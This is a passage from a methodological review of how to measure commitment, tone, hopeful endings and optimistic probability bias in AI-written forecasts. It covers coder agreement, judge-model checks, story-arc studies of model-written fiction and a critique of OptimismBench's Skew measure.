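A person or a judge model can find statements like sentence 3 by listing each outcome in the passage and who expects it, then looking for the writer's own view in the same sentence or nearby. Unlike sentence 3, "Some experts worry about job losses, but I expect employment to grow" takes a side. The person or model can also check whether the writer could claim to have been right whichever outcome occurred.

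*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) has a judge prompt that separates reports of other people's views from the author's own position, even when the author hedges that position. This prompt would probably classify sentence 3 as a report. Another prompt in the study labels a text "neutral" if it deliberately presents several perspectives without taking a side. But in a forecast, "the chances are about even" favors neither outcome and still gives a probability, so it should count as a commitment if the event is clear.

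In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) shows how much this type of answer can matter. The study put political questions to six AI systems in 7,500 conversations and counted any answer that took no position as a refusal. Earlier audits had counted only explicit refusals, which are rare. An audit of forecasts that looked only for "I can't predict this" would similarly miss every text like sentence 3.

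Older programs were poor at recognizing a lack of commitment. Jiang and de Marneffe tested two of them on 556 passages from the CommitmentBank, including 37 in which the speaker was uncommitted. One program found none of the 37. The other found 46% of them, but only 6% of the passages it labeled uncommitted were correctly labeled. Current judge models read far better, but any test of a judge should include plenty of passages in which the speaker is uncommitted.

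### Conditions, scenarios and vague quantities

Lehner and colleagues excluded conditional events from their analysis. That is the simplest rule, but some conditional forecasts are testable. Suppose a model gives the licensing law a 50% chance of passing by the end of 2028 if a Senate committee approves it by June 2027. This forecast can be scored like any other, but only if the committee approves the law by that date. Such forecasts need their own category, with a record of how often their conditions were met. Otherwise, a model could appear committed by attaching precise predictions to unlikely conditions.

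A conditional forecast may also give little information about whether the event will happen at all. If the committee has a 40% chance of approving the bill by June, the law's overall chance of passing is at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and could be as high as 80% if the law is certain to pass without that approval. The problem with sentence 4 is more basic, because "progress", "slow" and "falls short" are too vague to test.

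A report that describes three scenarios, a boom, a slowdown and a collapse, without saying how likely each one is will match almost any future. Adding probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% fixes this only if the scenarios have clear boundaries, cover every possibility and don't overlap. Covering every possibility usually requires a "none of these" category.

Vague claims are harder to code consistently. Lehner and colleagues discuss a forecast that the Iranian nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down". If the two sides negotiated a settlement, people could disagree about who had backed down. The researchers kept vague claims in their study and asked raters who had not seen the original forecasts to judge what happened. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. This method lets researchers score more forecasts, but it can't show that the writer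 committed to a clear prediction.

To measure commitment, coders should judge the wording without looking at the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a suitable test, which is whether ten people looking at the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. Its full checklist also requires a time zone, which is reasonable for a forecasting tournament but would disqualify nearly all ordinary prose. A prompt in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tells the judge to reject words such as "better" and "strong" unless the claim gives a way to measure them, and to use only the text provided, so outside knowledge can't fill in missing details.

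Rules for deciding outcomes later are less suitable for measuring commitment. *CruxBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, marks a question as unresolvable if the necessary data is missing or the evidence conflicts. If a government stops publishing a statistic in 2028, a 2026 forecast about that statistic can become unresolvable even though its wording is clear. The coder should record such a forecast as "clear wording, outcome unknown".

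Another way to test whether a claim conveys a probability is to ask several readers to estimate it. If their estimates are close together, the average is a fair summary of the wording, according to *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. If the estimates vary widely, the text contains no meaningful forecast. This works well for doubtful cases but is too slow to use on every sentence.

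### Precise claims that nobody would dispute

The forecast "There is a 99% chance that an AI company will release a new model in 2027" meets every requirement of the coding scheme, but it has little value because the event is almost certain. Sometimes the predicted event has already happened. Soru and Marshall had to discard forecasts of this kind before scoring their system.

Metaxas and Leigh graded predictions as easy, medium or hard to allow for such differences. One pundit put Australia's 2010 election on August 28 and was wrong by a week, while another was right with "August or September". The grades were the researchers' personal opinions, however. Informativeness can instead be measured by comparing the forecast probability p with a base rate b:

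$$I = (p-b)^2$$

Squaring the distance gives it a useful meaning. If p is correct, I is the average amount by which the forecast will beat the base rate on the Brier score. The base rates below are invented:

| Forecast | Probability | Base rate | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company releases a new model in 2027 | 99% | 98% | 0.0001 |
| A company passes $200 billion in AI revenue for 2028 | 70% | 60% | 0.01 |
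| Congress passes the licensing law by the end of 2028 | 30% | 5% | 0.0625 |
| The same law, from a reckless forecaster | 95% | 5% | 0.81 |

The last row shows why informativeness can't replace accuracy. Anyone can score highly on informativeness by making extreme predictions, so the measure is useful mainly for finding safe predictions. A forecaster with no special knowledge of a bill should give a probability close to the base rate, so a low score is appropriate in that case.

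Choosing the base rate takes judgment. If 5% of similar bills pass, a 30% forecast is quite informative. Among bills that reach a final vote, the base rate may be closer to 30%, which makes the forecast less informative, or higher, which means the forecast puts the bill's chances below the base rate. For events with no close precedent, such as record AI revenue, the average forecast from other models or people at the same date is a reasonable substitute. The researcher should choose the comparison before seeing the model's probabilities.

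### Agreement between coders

Two people should code a sample independently before anyone relies on the commitment rate. Cohen's kappa compares their observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Suppose two coders judge 100 claims. Both accept 22 as committed and both reject 66. The first coder alone accepts another eight, and the second alone accepts another four. They agree on 88% of the claims. The first accepts 30% of all claims and the second 26%, so by chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.74 = 59.6% of them. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.596)/(1 − 0.596), or about 0.70.

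Now suppose the texts are vaguer. Both coders accept four claims, both reject 86, and each accepts five that the other rejects. Agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls to 0.39. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four studies with few positive labels, where raw agreement exceeded 85% but a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.45. Kappa is low partly because committed claims are rare, but also because the coders disagree about which claims are committed. Both report a commitment rate of 9%, yet they agree on only four of the 14 claims that either accepted.

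Better instructions can greatly improve agreement between coders. Saurí and Pustejovsky report a kappa of 0.82 for FactBank's labels, whose coders had the tests with contradictory endings. They compare this with a study by Rubin in which coders sorted statements into five levels of certainty. Kappa in that study was 0.15 at first and rose to 0.41 with stricter instructions. The tasks and texts differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap between the two studies.

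Removing difficult cases also raises agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.53 for the full CommitmentBank and 0.74 for the 556 passages that Jiang and de Marneffe used, which they had selected because at least 80% of the ratings fell in the same broad range. A study of forecasts should keep the disputed claims in its sample and calculate a separate kappa for each of the six questions to show where coders disagree. Coders will probably agree on deadlines much more often than on whether an event is clear.

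### Checking a judge model

A judge model can apply the same six questions to thousands of forecasts, quoting the words behind each answer as it does when extracting hedges. In the study of cryptocurrency posts, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.75 with human labels on whether a post contained a prediction. Deciding whether a prediction is resolvable is a different task, so agreement with human labels needs to be checked separately.

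*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model judge with each human coder in turn, by how well each agrees with the remaining coders. It makes a small allowance in the judge's favor because a model is cheaper than a person. If the judge beats at least half the coders with this allowance, the test supports replacing human coders with it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead tests whether a mixed panel of people and models agrees about as well as an all-human panel.

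Passing either test means little if the human coders disagree, so *AltRA-Test* recommends reporting their agreement alongside the result and running a new check for each task. Neither test can detect mistakes that people and models share. If the coders and the model all treat "AI will help humanity build a brighter future" as a firm prediction because it contains "will", they will agree closely on a commitment rate that is wrong.

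Control sentences with known answers can catch some of these shared mistakes. de Marneffe and colleagues put two in every questionnaire and excluded anyone who missed either. Controls for forecasts could include a precise 10% prediction, a confident slogan and a balanced statement with no probability. A judge that accepts the slogan or rejects the 10% prediction is measuring how confident the writing sounds.

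## Scoring the tone of a forecast and its ending

A coder who asks the six questions about commitment will reject the last sentence of the example forecast, "With careful stewardship, AI will help humanity build a brighter future." Readers may still remember it best, because it comes last and sounds hopeful. Measuring how hopeful a forecast sounds requires scoring the tone of the whole text and examining its ending separately.

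### Word lists, classifiers and judge models

The oldest method adds up scores from a list of positive and negative words. It is as quick as counting hedges and goes wrong for the same reason, which is that the program ignores the words around each match. Suppose an invented list counts "strong" and "growth" as positive, and "risk", "war", "attacks", "loss" and "falls" as negative:

| Phrase | Positive words | Negative words | Score | The news |
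|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk of war falls" | 0 | 3 | −3 | good |
| "Strong growth in attacks" | 2 | 1 | +1 | bad |
| "Training loss falls" | 0 | 2 | −2 | good (the model is learning) |
| "There is a 5% chance of war" | 0 | 1 | −1 | depends on what people expected |

The first three scores point the wrong way. The fourth would be the same if the chance of war were 95%.

A word list made for the subject removes some of these errors. The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald built one for company reports because general lists count routine accounting words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) also recommends adapting a general list to its subject. A list for forecasts about AI could ignore "loss" in "training loss", but no list of single words can score "falls" correctly, because it is good news about risk and bad news about revenue.

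*Towards a science of human stories* (2017), which studies emotion in fiction, warns that word lists usually do worse than random on single sentences. It therefore scores at least 10,000 words at a time, so that chance errors cancel out. A forecast about falling risks would still get a negative score at any length, because the scoring errors would all go in the same direction.

A classifier trained on labeled texts can take the whole phrase into account. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) analyzes fiction with a classifier that has an average accuracy of 93% across 15 sets of texts. However, many classifiers are trained on reviews and social media posts, where people use warm words for things they like. The tone of a forecast doesn't always match the outcome it predicts, and such a classifier may score the outcome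 instead of the wording.

Two pairs of sentences can test whether a classifier measures tone separately from the predicted outcome. "The law will pass" and "The law will pass, a welcome step" differ only in tone, so their scores should differ. "Unemployment will rise to 8%" and "Unemployment will fall to 3%" are equally plain, so a measure of tone alone should score them the same. Most classifiers will probably fail on the second pair. Researchers can still use them, but should describe the scores as a mixture of tone and outcome.

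Classifiers often label each text positive, negative or neutral. Skórski, Landowska and Rajda (2025), in *Mapping Technological Futures*, combine the labels into an average:

$$T = \frac{N^+ - N^-}{N^+ + N^0 + N^-}$$

Here N⁺, N⁰ and N⁻ are the numbers of positive, neutral and negative texts. If a classifier labels sentence 6 of the example positive, sentence 4 (on slower progress) negative and the other four neutral, the forecast scores (1 − 1)/6 = 0, even though it ends on a positive sentence.

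Skórski and colleagues applied this to about 1.5 million posts that 400 technology influencers wrote between 2021 and March 2023. They also measured hope, by adding scores for anticipation and trust, and anxiety, by adding scores for anticipation and fear. Hope scored higher than anxiety overall, especially in posts about machine learning. But both sums include anticipation, so this means only that the posts expressed more trust than fear. A post can express trust in a company's product without expressing hope about the future.

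A judge model is the best choice for separating tone from outcome because it can follow a definition. Researchers should prompt it to rate how positive the wording is from −1 to 1, and include the two test pairs as examples. They should not ask it whether the ending is good, since it may rate the quality of the writing instead. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models for fiction are much worse at picking the better story when a person wrote it and a model wrote the alternative, apparently because they are biased toward model-written text. A judge could have the same bias, so researchers should compare its scores with human ratings separately for human-written and model-written texts.

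### Drawing a tone curve

A tone curve tracks how the wording changes from beginning to end:

1. Remove headings and tables, and discard incomplete texts. In Kozachek's corpus, 418 of the 1,080 scenarios from one version of GPT-3 were incomplete, so they had no real ending to score.
2. Split the text into parts of equal length, for example ten.
3. Score each part separately, in random order if a judge model does the scoring, so that it can't guess which part is the ending.
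4. Smooth the curve by averaging each score with its neighbors.
5. Subtract the average of all the unsmoothed scores from the unsmoothed score of the last part.

For k parts with scores s, the last step gives the ending lift:

$$L = s_k - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i$$

Here are invented scores for a 1,000-word scenario in which an AI accident leads to new safety rules:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
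|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The average score is −0.07, so the ending lift is 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57. Using the smoothed score for the last part would reduce the lift to 0.37, because smoothing blends the ending with the gloomier part before it. The smoothed curve is useful only for seeing the overall shape.

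The amount of smoothing is partly a matter of taste. *Audio-Visual Sentiment Analysis for Learning Emotional Arcs in Movies* (2017) lists 5%, 10% and 20% of a film's length as common windows, while averaging three parts out of ten gives a 30% window. *SentimentArcs* (2021), a method for novels, standardizes each text's scores to the same average and spread before smoothing. This makes the shapes of the curves easier to compare but removes any difference in how positive two writers are overall.

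Forecasts are short for this kind of analysis. *Emotion Granularity from Text* cites a test in which curves from word lists closely matched the true curves when each window held at least 100 short texts, such as tweets. A 1,000-word scenario has only about 50 sentences. One solution is to average the curves of many forecasts. The last tenths of 200 such scenarios contain 20,000 words in total, enough for a word list to show whether endings are generally warmer, but not whether a particular ending is.

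### Story arcs

Researchers who study fiction sort these curves into a few types, called story arcs. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025) describes the best-known set. Reagan and colleagues scored 1,327 works of English fiction with a word list, analyzed the curves in three different ways and found broad support for six shapes. The forecasts in the last column are invented:

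| Arc | Movement | A forecast with this shape |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | A cheap vaccine spreads and deaths drop every year |
| Tragedy | fall | Job losses spread from one industry to the next |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | An AI accident leads to rules that work |
| Icarus | rise, fall | An investment boom ends in a crash |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | A boom, a crash and a recovery |
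| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | A crash, a recovery and a worse crash |

An arc can follow either the tone of the words or the fortunes of the main character, and these can differ, as when a narrator describes a disaster cheerfully. Most forecasts have no main character, so the coder has to decide whose fortunes to follow. If AI companies prosper while their former employees struggle, for example, the arc rises or falls depending on which group the coder chooses.

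### What makes an ending hopeful

An ending can have positive wording, a good outcome, or a closing appeal to hope after a bad outcome. These need separate codes, because a text can have any one of them without a good outcome being likely. Apart from sentence 6, the endings below are invented:

| Ending | Positive wording | Good outcome | Appeal to hope after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By 2035, malaria kills nobody in 40 countries where it used to." | no | yes | no |
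| "Unemployment reaches 20% and the retraining program closes." | no | no | no |
| "The grid failure killed thousands, but the survivors can still build a kinder world." | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence 6: "With careful stewardship, AI will help humanity build a brighter future." | yes | only with careful stewardship | no |

Sentence 6 is clearly worded positively, but its good outcome depends on a condition, and the forecast never indicates whether anyone will meet it. The coder should therefore record "conditional" instead of "yes". The sentence doesn't count as an appeal to hope, although it sounds like one, because nothing bad enough has happened in the forecast. Sentence 3 mentions worries about jobs, and sentence 4 says only that progress may slow.

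If sentence 5 had described a grid failure that killed thousands, the same closing words would be an appeal to hope after a bad outcome. A classifier that reads only the last sentence would score both versions the same. Coders should therefore judge the wording from the last part alone and the other two from the whole text. They also need a code for endings that leave the outcome open.

None of the three codes measures optimism in the sense of overrating good outcomes. Measuring that requires either actual results or probabilities, which *OptimismBench* (2026) collects from models. Tone may still be a clue to this kind of optimism, since economists have used the tone of human forecasts to predict errors in the accompanying numbers.

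### GPT-4 and the missing unhappy endings

The best-known evidence on how models end stories is in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of recent, lesser-known films and changed the names. GPT-4 wrote a summary for each film from the altered title, opening situation and genre. Sixteen people with training in English or experience in story analysis labeled 440 of the texts, with three people reading each one. These readers labeled how the characters' fortunes changed, using seven arcs. Six were the arcs above, with tragedy renamed "riches to rags", and the seventh was a double version of man in a hole.

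GPT-4 almost never let things end badly in two of the arcs that do so:

| Arc | Human stories | GPT-4 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to rags (steady fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to riches (steady rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's stories followed the man-in-a-hole arc, which was also the most common arc in the human stories. If GPT-4 wrote half of the labeled texts, about three of its stories were steady falls and about four followed the Oedipus arc. With counts this small, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with the human stories is too large to be chance. Differences in subject can't easily explain the contrast either, because each pair of stories shared a genre and a starting point.

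Tian and colleagues also plotted the main character's emotions over the course of each story. GPT-4 chose three adjectives for the character's feelings in each sentence, and the researchers used a word list to convert them into scores. The GPT-4 stories were more positive than the films, and the gap widened from the middle to the end. This is weaker evidence than the human labels because GPT-4 may have chosen overly positive adjectives for characters in its own stories. The GPT-4 stories also reached the major setback and the climax earlier than the films. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced these events briefly and resolved them quickly.

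They suggest that training on human preferences may have pushed the model towards positive writing, but they did not test this. They found that prompting models to consider story arcs made the stories' structures more varied. GPT-4's happy endings therefore seem to be at least partly a default that a prompt can change.

### Newer models and other kinds of text

Later studies mostly find the same lean, though they measure different things. Nonaka and Perry had four models from 2024 write about 250 science-fiction stories each. They linked pairs of characters who appeared in the same short passage, and labeled each link positive (+1) or negative (−1) by the tone of the passages the pair shared. The average was 0.66 for GPT-4o, between 0.24 and 0.37 for GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, and −0.06 for 168 human stories. That means about 83% of the links in GPT-4o's stories were positive,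 compared with 47% in the human ones.

The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly books old enough to be out of copyright, so some of the difference may be between old and modern science fiction. The method also measures the mood of shared scenes throughout a story, not its ending.

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) avoids the problem of age by having people and a model take turns writing the same stories. The model's turns were only 0.093 more positive than the people's, about a quarter of the standard deviation. The model also followed the person's tone more than twice as strongly as the person followed the model's. A gloomy prompt may therefore produce a gloomy forecast, whatever the model's usual tone.

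According to *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), model-written characters are more likely than human-written ones to reach a definite conclusion. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, and found that the stories favoured stability over change and tradition over growth. Forecasts in which everything settles down in a similar way would understate how much may change, even if their endings weren't cheerful.

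The positive lean also appears outside fiction. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models hold group chats in assigned roles and scored the tone with VADER, a program based on a word list. The models were more positive than people in two collections of human chats, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from one of the collections. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. Reasoning is now standard in leading models, so figures from GPT-4 and GPT-4o may overstate the lean in current models.

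Bian and colleagues also examined two sets of ratings that developers use to train chat models. In both, the answers people or models preferred were more positive on average than those they rejected. This fits Tian and colleagues' suggestion about preference training, but the better answers may have happened to be more positive.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six open models to write roughly a million personas, which are short profiles of imaginary Americans. The more of a profile the model wrote, the more positive the profile became. Free-form descriptions often used words like "love", "proud" and "community", and hardship was notably absent. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the shorter profiles were tables with entries such as "Employed" and "Bachelor's". Such entries have almost no tone, so the tone was almost bound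 to change once the model wrote in sentences.

When a model used these personas to simulate the 2024 US presidential election, the results moved further from the real vote as the model-written share of each profile grew. In one test, every simulated state voted Democratic when the model used the most detailed profiles. The positive tone may have contributed, but the profiles changed in many other ways too.

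Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts, mostly student essays. With a Llama 3.1 model, the texts became slightly less positive, with the average tone falling from 0.132 to 0.114. An argument is closer to a forecast than a film plot is, but a rewritten text also takes its tone from the original, so the model has less room to add its own.

Their results also show why researchers should report tone changes as differences, not percentages. The average change was +629%, while the median was −15%. A text whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.101 has changed by only 0.1, but that is a 10,000% increase, and a few such texts can dominate the average.

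*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys work that combines theories of narrative with language models. It finds that research on generating narratives lags behind research on understanding them in several ways, including how far it explores nonfiction.

These studies make it reasonable to suspect that models end forecasts too hopefully, but they can't establish it because they used fiction and one-paragraph personas rather than forecasts. A writer can give a story a happy ending to please readers without believing that such things usually happen, and no real event can prove the ending wrong.

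### Few measurements on scenarios

Few studies have directly measured model-written scenarios, and none of the closest ones measured how a model ends a scenario when it is free to choose the ending. Kozachek did not measure tone, and the one-sentence scenarios in that study have no separate ending.

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029 about harms from AI in the news. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a law requiring transparency about AI had passed. 234 people rated 117 pairs of stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The severity of the harm averaged 3.66 in the original stories and was 0.38 lower in the rewritten ones. In one rewritten story, rated 2 points less severe than the original, a reader trapped in partisan news regains control of her opinions because labels on AI-written articles lead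 her to look for other views.

Severity ratings are a good way to measure the outcome separately from the tone. But we can't use these ratings to infer GPT-4's own preference, because the prompt first asked for a harm and then for a rewrite in light of the law. Plausibility fell by only 0.03 from an average of 3.94, so readers found the milder stories almost as believable. Evidently, a hopeful ending can seem plausible whether or not the law would work.

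*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reuses these prompts, which tell the model not to resolve the harms or add any analysis at the end. Grim endings in those scenarios therefore reflect the instructions.

### A test of endings

A better test would let the model choose the ending and compare its choices with its own probabilities. Researchers could take 50 questions with a clear good and bad outcome, such as whether US traffic deaths will be lower in 2032 than in 2026. In separate conversations, the model would give a probability for each question and write four scenarios of about 800 words. The prompt should neutrally ask what will happen, because asking how to reach a goal calls for a scenario that ends well. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) calls the first kind of scenario predictive and the second normative, and distinguishes both from explorative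 scenarios, which are about what can happen.

The test relies mainly on the choice of questions. Suppose the model gives the good outcome a 70% chance on 25 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 25. If its scenarios follow those probabilities, half will end well, because 70% and 30% average 50%. If it always writes the likelier outcome, half will still end well. A much higher share would therefore show that its stories are more hopeful than its forecasts.

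Suppose 140 of the 200 scenarios, or 70%, end well. If the within-question correlation is 0.5, the 200 texts provide about as much information as 80 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The excess of 20 points would then be too large to attribute to chance. Only the actual outcomes could show whether the endings or the probabilities were closer to the truth.

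People should write scenarios from the same prompts for comparison, since they may also prefer happy endings. Coders should not know who wrote each text, and should record tone, outcome and appeals to hope separately. Giving a base model and its chat version the same test and the same page of examples would show whether chat training changes the endings.

Measuring closing appeals to hope requires a second set of prompts that specify a bad outcome in advance, for example "Traffic deaths double by 2032. Describe how this happens." The model can't make the outcome good, so any rise in optimism at the end must come from the wording or from something hopeful added after the deaths. Coders would count how often models and human writers add such an ending. They could then remove it and ask a new group of readers how likely the bad outcome seems with and without it.

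## Testing whether probabilities lean towards good outcomes

A model can end every scenario on a hopeful note and still assign accurate probabilities to bad outcomes. To detect optimism, researchers have to check whether its probabilities are too high for good outcomes or too low for bad ones.

The usual error measures don't show whether forecasts lean towards good or bad outcomes. Expected calibration error, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines it, groups forecasts with similar probabilities and averages the absolute gap between the forecasts in each group and the share of events that happened. The Brier score squares each error, which also removes its sign. Suppose half of 100 hoped-for events happen. A model that gives each event a 70% chance and a model that gives each a 30% chance both have a calibration error of 20 percentage points and a Brier score of 0.29, even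 though the first overestimates the chance of good outcomes and the second underestimates it.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a model of calibration that keeps the direction. It relates the stated probability p to the true probability q through their log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

An α below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, while β measures a shift towards or away from the event. When α is 1, β is −0.85 for the model that gives 70% and +0.85 for the one that gives 30%. A shift towards an event is optimistic only if the event is good. The people in that study judged whether a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukemia, so a shift towards that event would be pessimistic.

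Asking only about good events makes it hard to tell optimism from a yes-lean, a habit of giving high probabilities to whatever the question mentions. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. Either optimism about learners or a yes-lean could explain the error.

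Models sometimes lean towards "yes" when forecasting. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models from 2023 a set of 31 tournament questions, on topics ranging from interest rates to conflict in the Middle East. The average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models, like some survey respondents, tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. This habit would look like optimism if the questions were about good news and like pessimism if they were about disasters.

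### Asking about success and failure separately

In *OptimismBench*, published in July 2026, Seonglae Cho and Adriano Koshiyama asked for both the probability that an outcome happens and the probability that it doesn't. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas such as business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked the model in one question for the probability that the student passes, and in another for the probability that the student does not. The model answers each with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a brief reason.

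They call their measure Skew:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

If a model gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, Skew is 60 − 50 = +10, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. They averaged Skew over the scenarios for each of 16 models, after dropping answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals. Keeping those answers changes a model's score by at most 1.3 points.

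| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

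Every score differs significantly from zero, so the authors describe 14 models as optimistic and two as pessimistic. The scores are also stable. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the scores of four models by less than a point. Across 17 models and six languages, the standard deviation between models was 7.2 points, while the same model's scores varied by only 1.5 points between languages.

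Another 15 items stated the probability outright, for example that a graduate program admits 25% of applicants. The average Skew on these items was 0.00. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

They also compared 11 base models with their chat versions:

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
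| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Chat training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Some of the base figures are less reliable, because the researchers could read only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model. But the contrast between Qwen and Llama doesn't depend on those three models, and it is good evidence that training after the base stage affects Skew.

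### Why Skew does not identify optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives a simpler version:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

Skew measures how far a model's probabilities for success and failure are from adding up to 100. This is a measure of incoherence, meaning disagreement between answers to logically related questions, rather than of optimism. If the model swapped its two probabilities, its Skew would not change. A measure of optimism should change sign, because the model would have gone from expecting one outcome to expecting the other.

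A number that does change is the balanced estimate, the average of the chance of success the model gives directly and the chance implied by its answer about failure:

$$B = \frac{P(\text{success}) + \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)}{2}$$

| Success | Failure | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +20 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | 77.5 |
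| 15 | 70 | −15 | 22.5 |

The model in the first row favors neither outcome but gets the highest Skew. The second and third rows show opposite views of the future, yet both have a Skew of zero. The 70 and 15 come from the abstract of *OptimismBench*, where they are a model's chances for a startup's success and failure. That forecast looks hopeful, but it is pessimistic by the paper's own formula. An example in the appendix has the same problem. GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and *OptimismBench* describes the resulting Skew of −8 as a pessimistic response.

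Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails. If heads wins a prize, that person is optimistic, but Skew is zero. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1 on a set of questions first used with people. A model that did the same on these scenarios would get a Skew near zero however optimistic its probabilities were.

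The sum can also differ from 100 when neither answer is more desirable. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label such as "neutral" applied to a pair of sentences and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities the model stated added up to 105.4 on average, but the total was 73.6 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. On Skew, the same model would therefore be mildly optimistic or severely pessimistic, depending on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

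Most of the excess in the stated probabilities came from the questions containing "not". The failure questions in *OptimismBench* also typically contain "not", while the success questions don't, so a similar wording effect could raise Skew there.

### The two components and the missing control

Cho and Koshiyama also split Skew into two components, the average answer about success minus 50 and the average answer about failure minus 50. This keeps the information that adding them discards. The last column below is the balanced estimate, calculated from their figures for six models:

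| Model | Success minus 50 | Failure minus 50 | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
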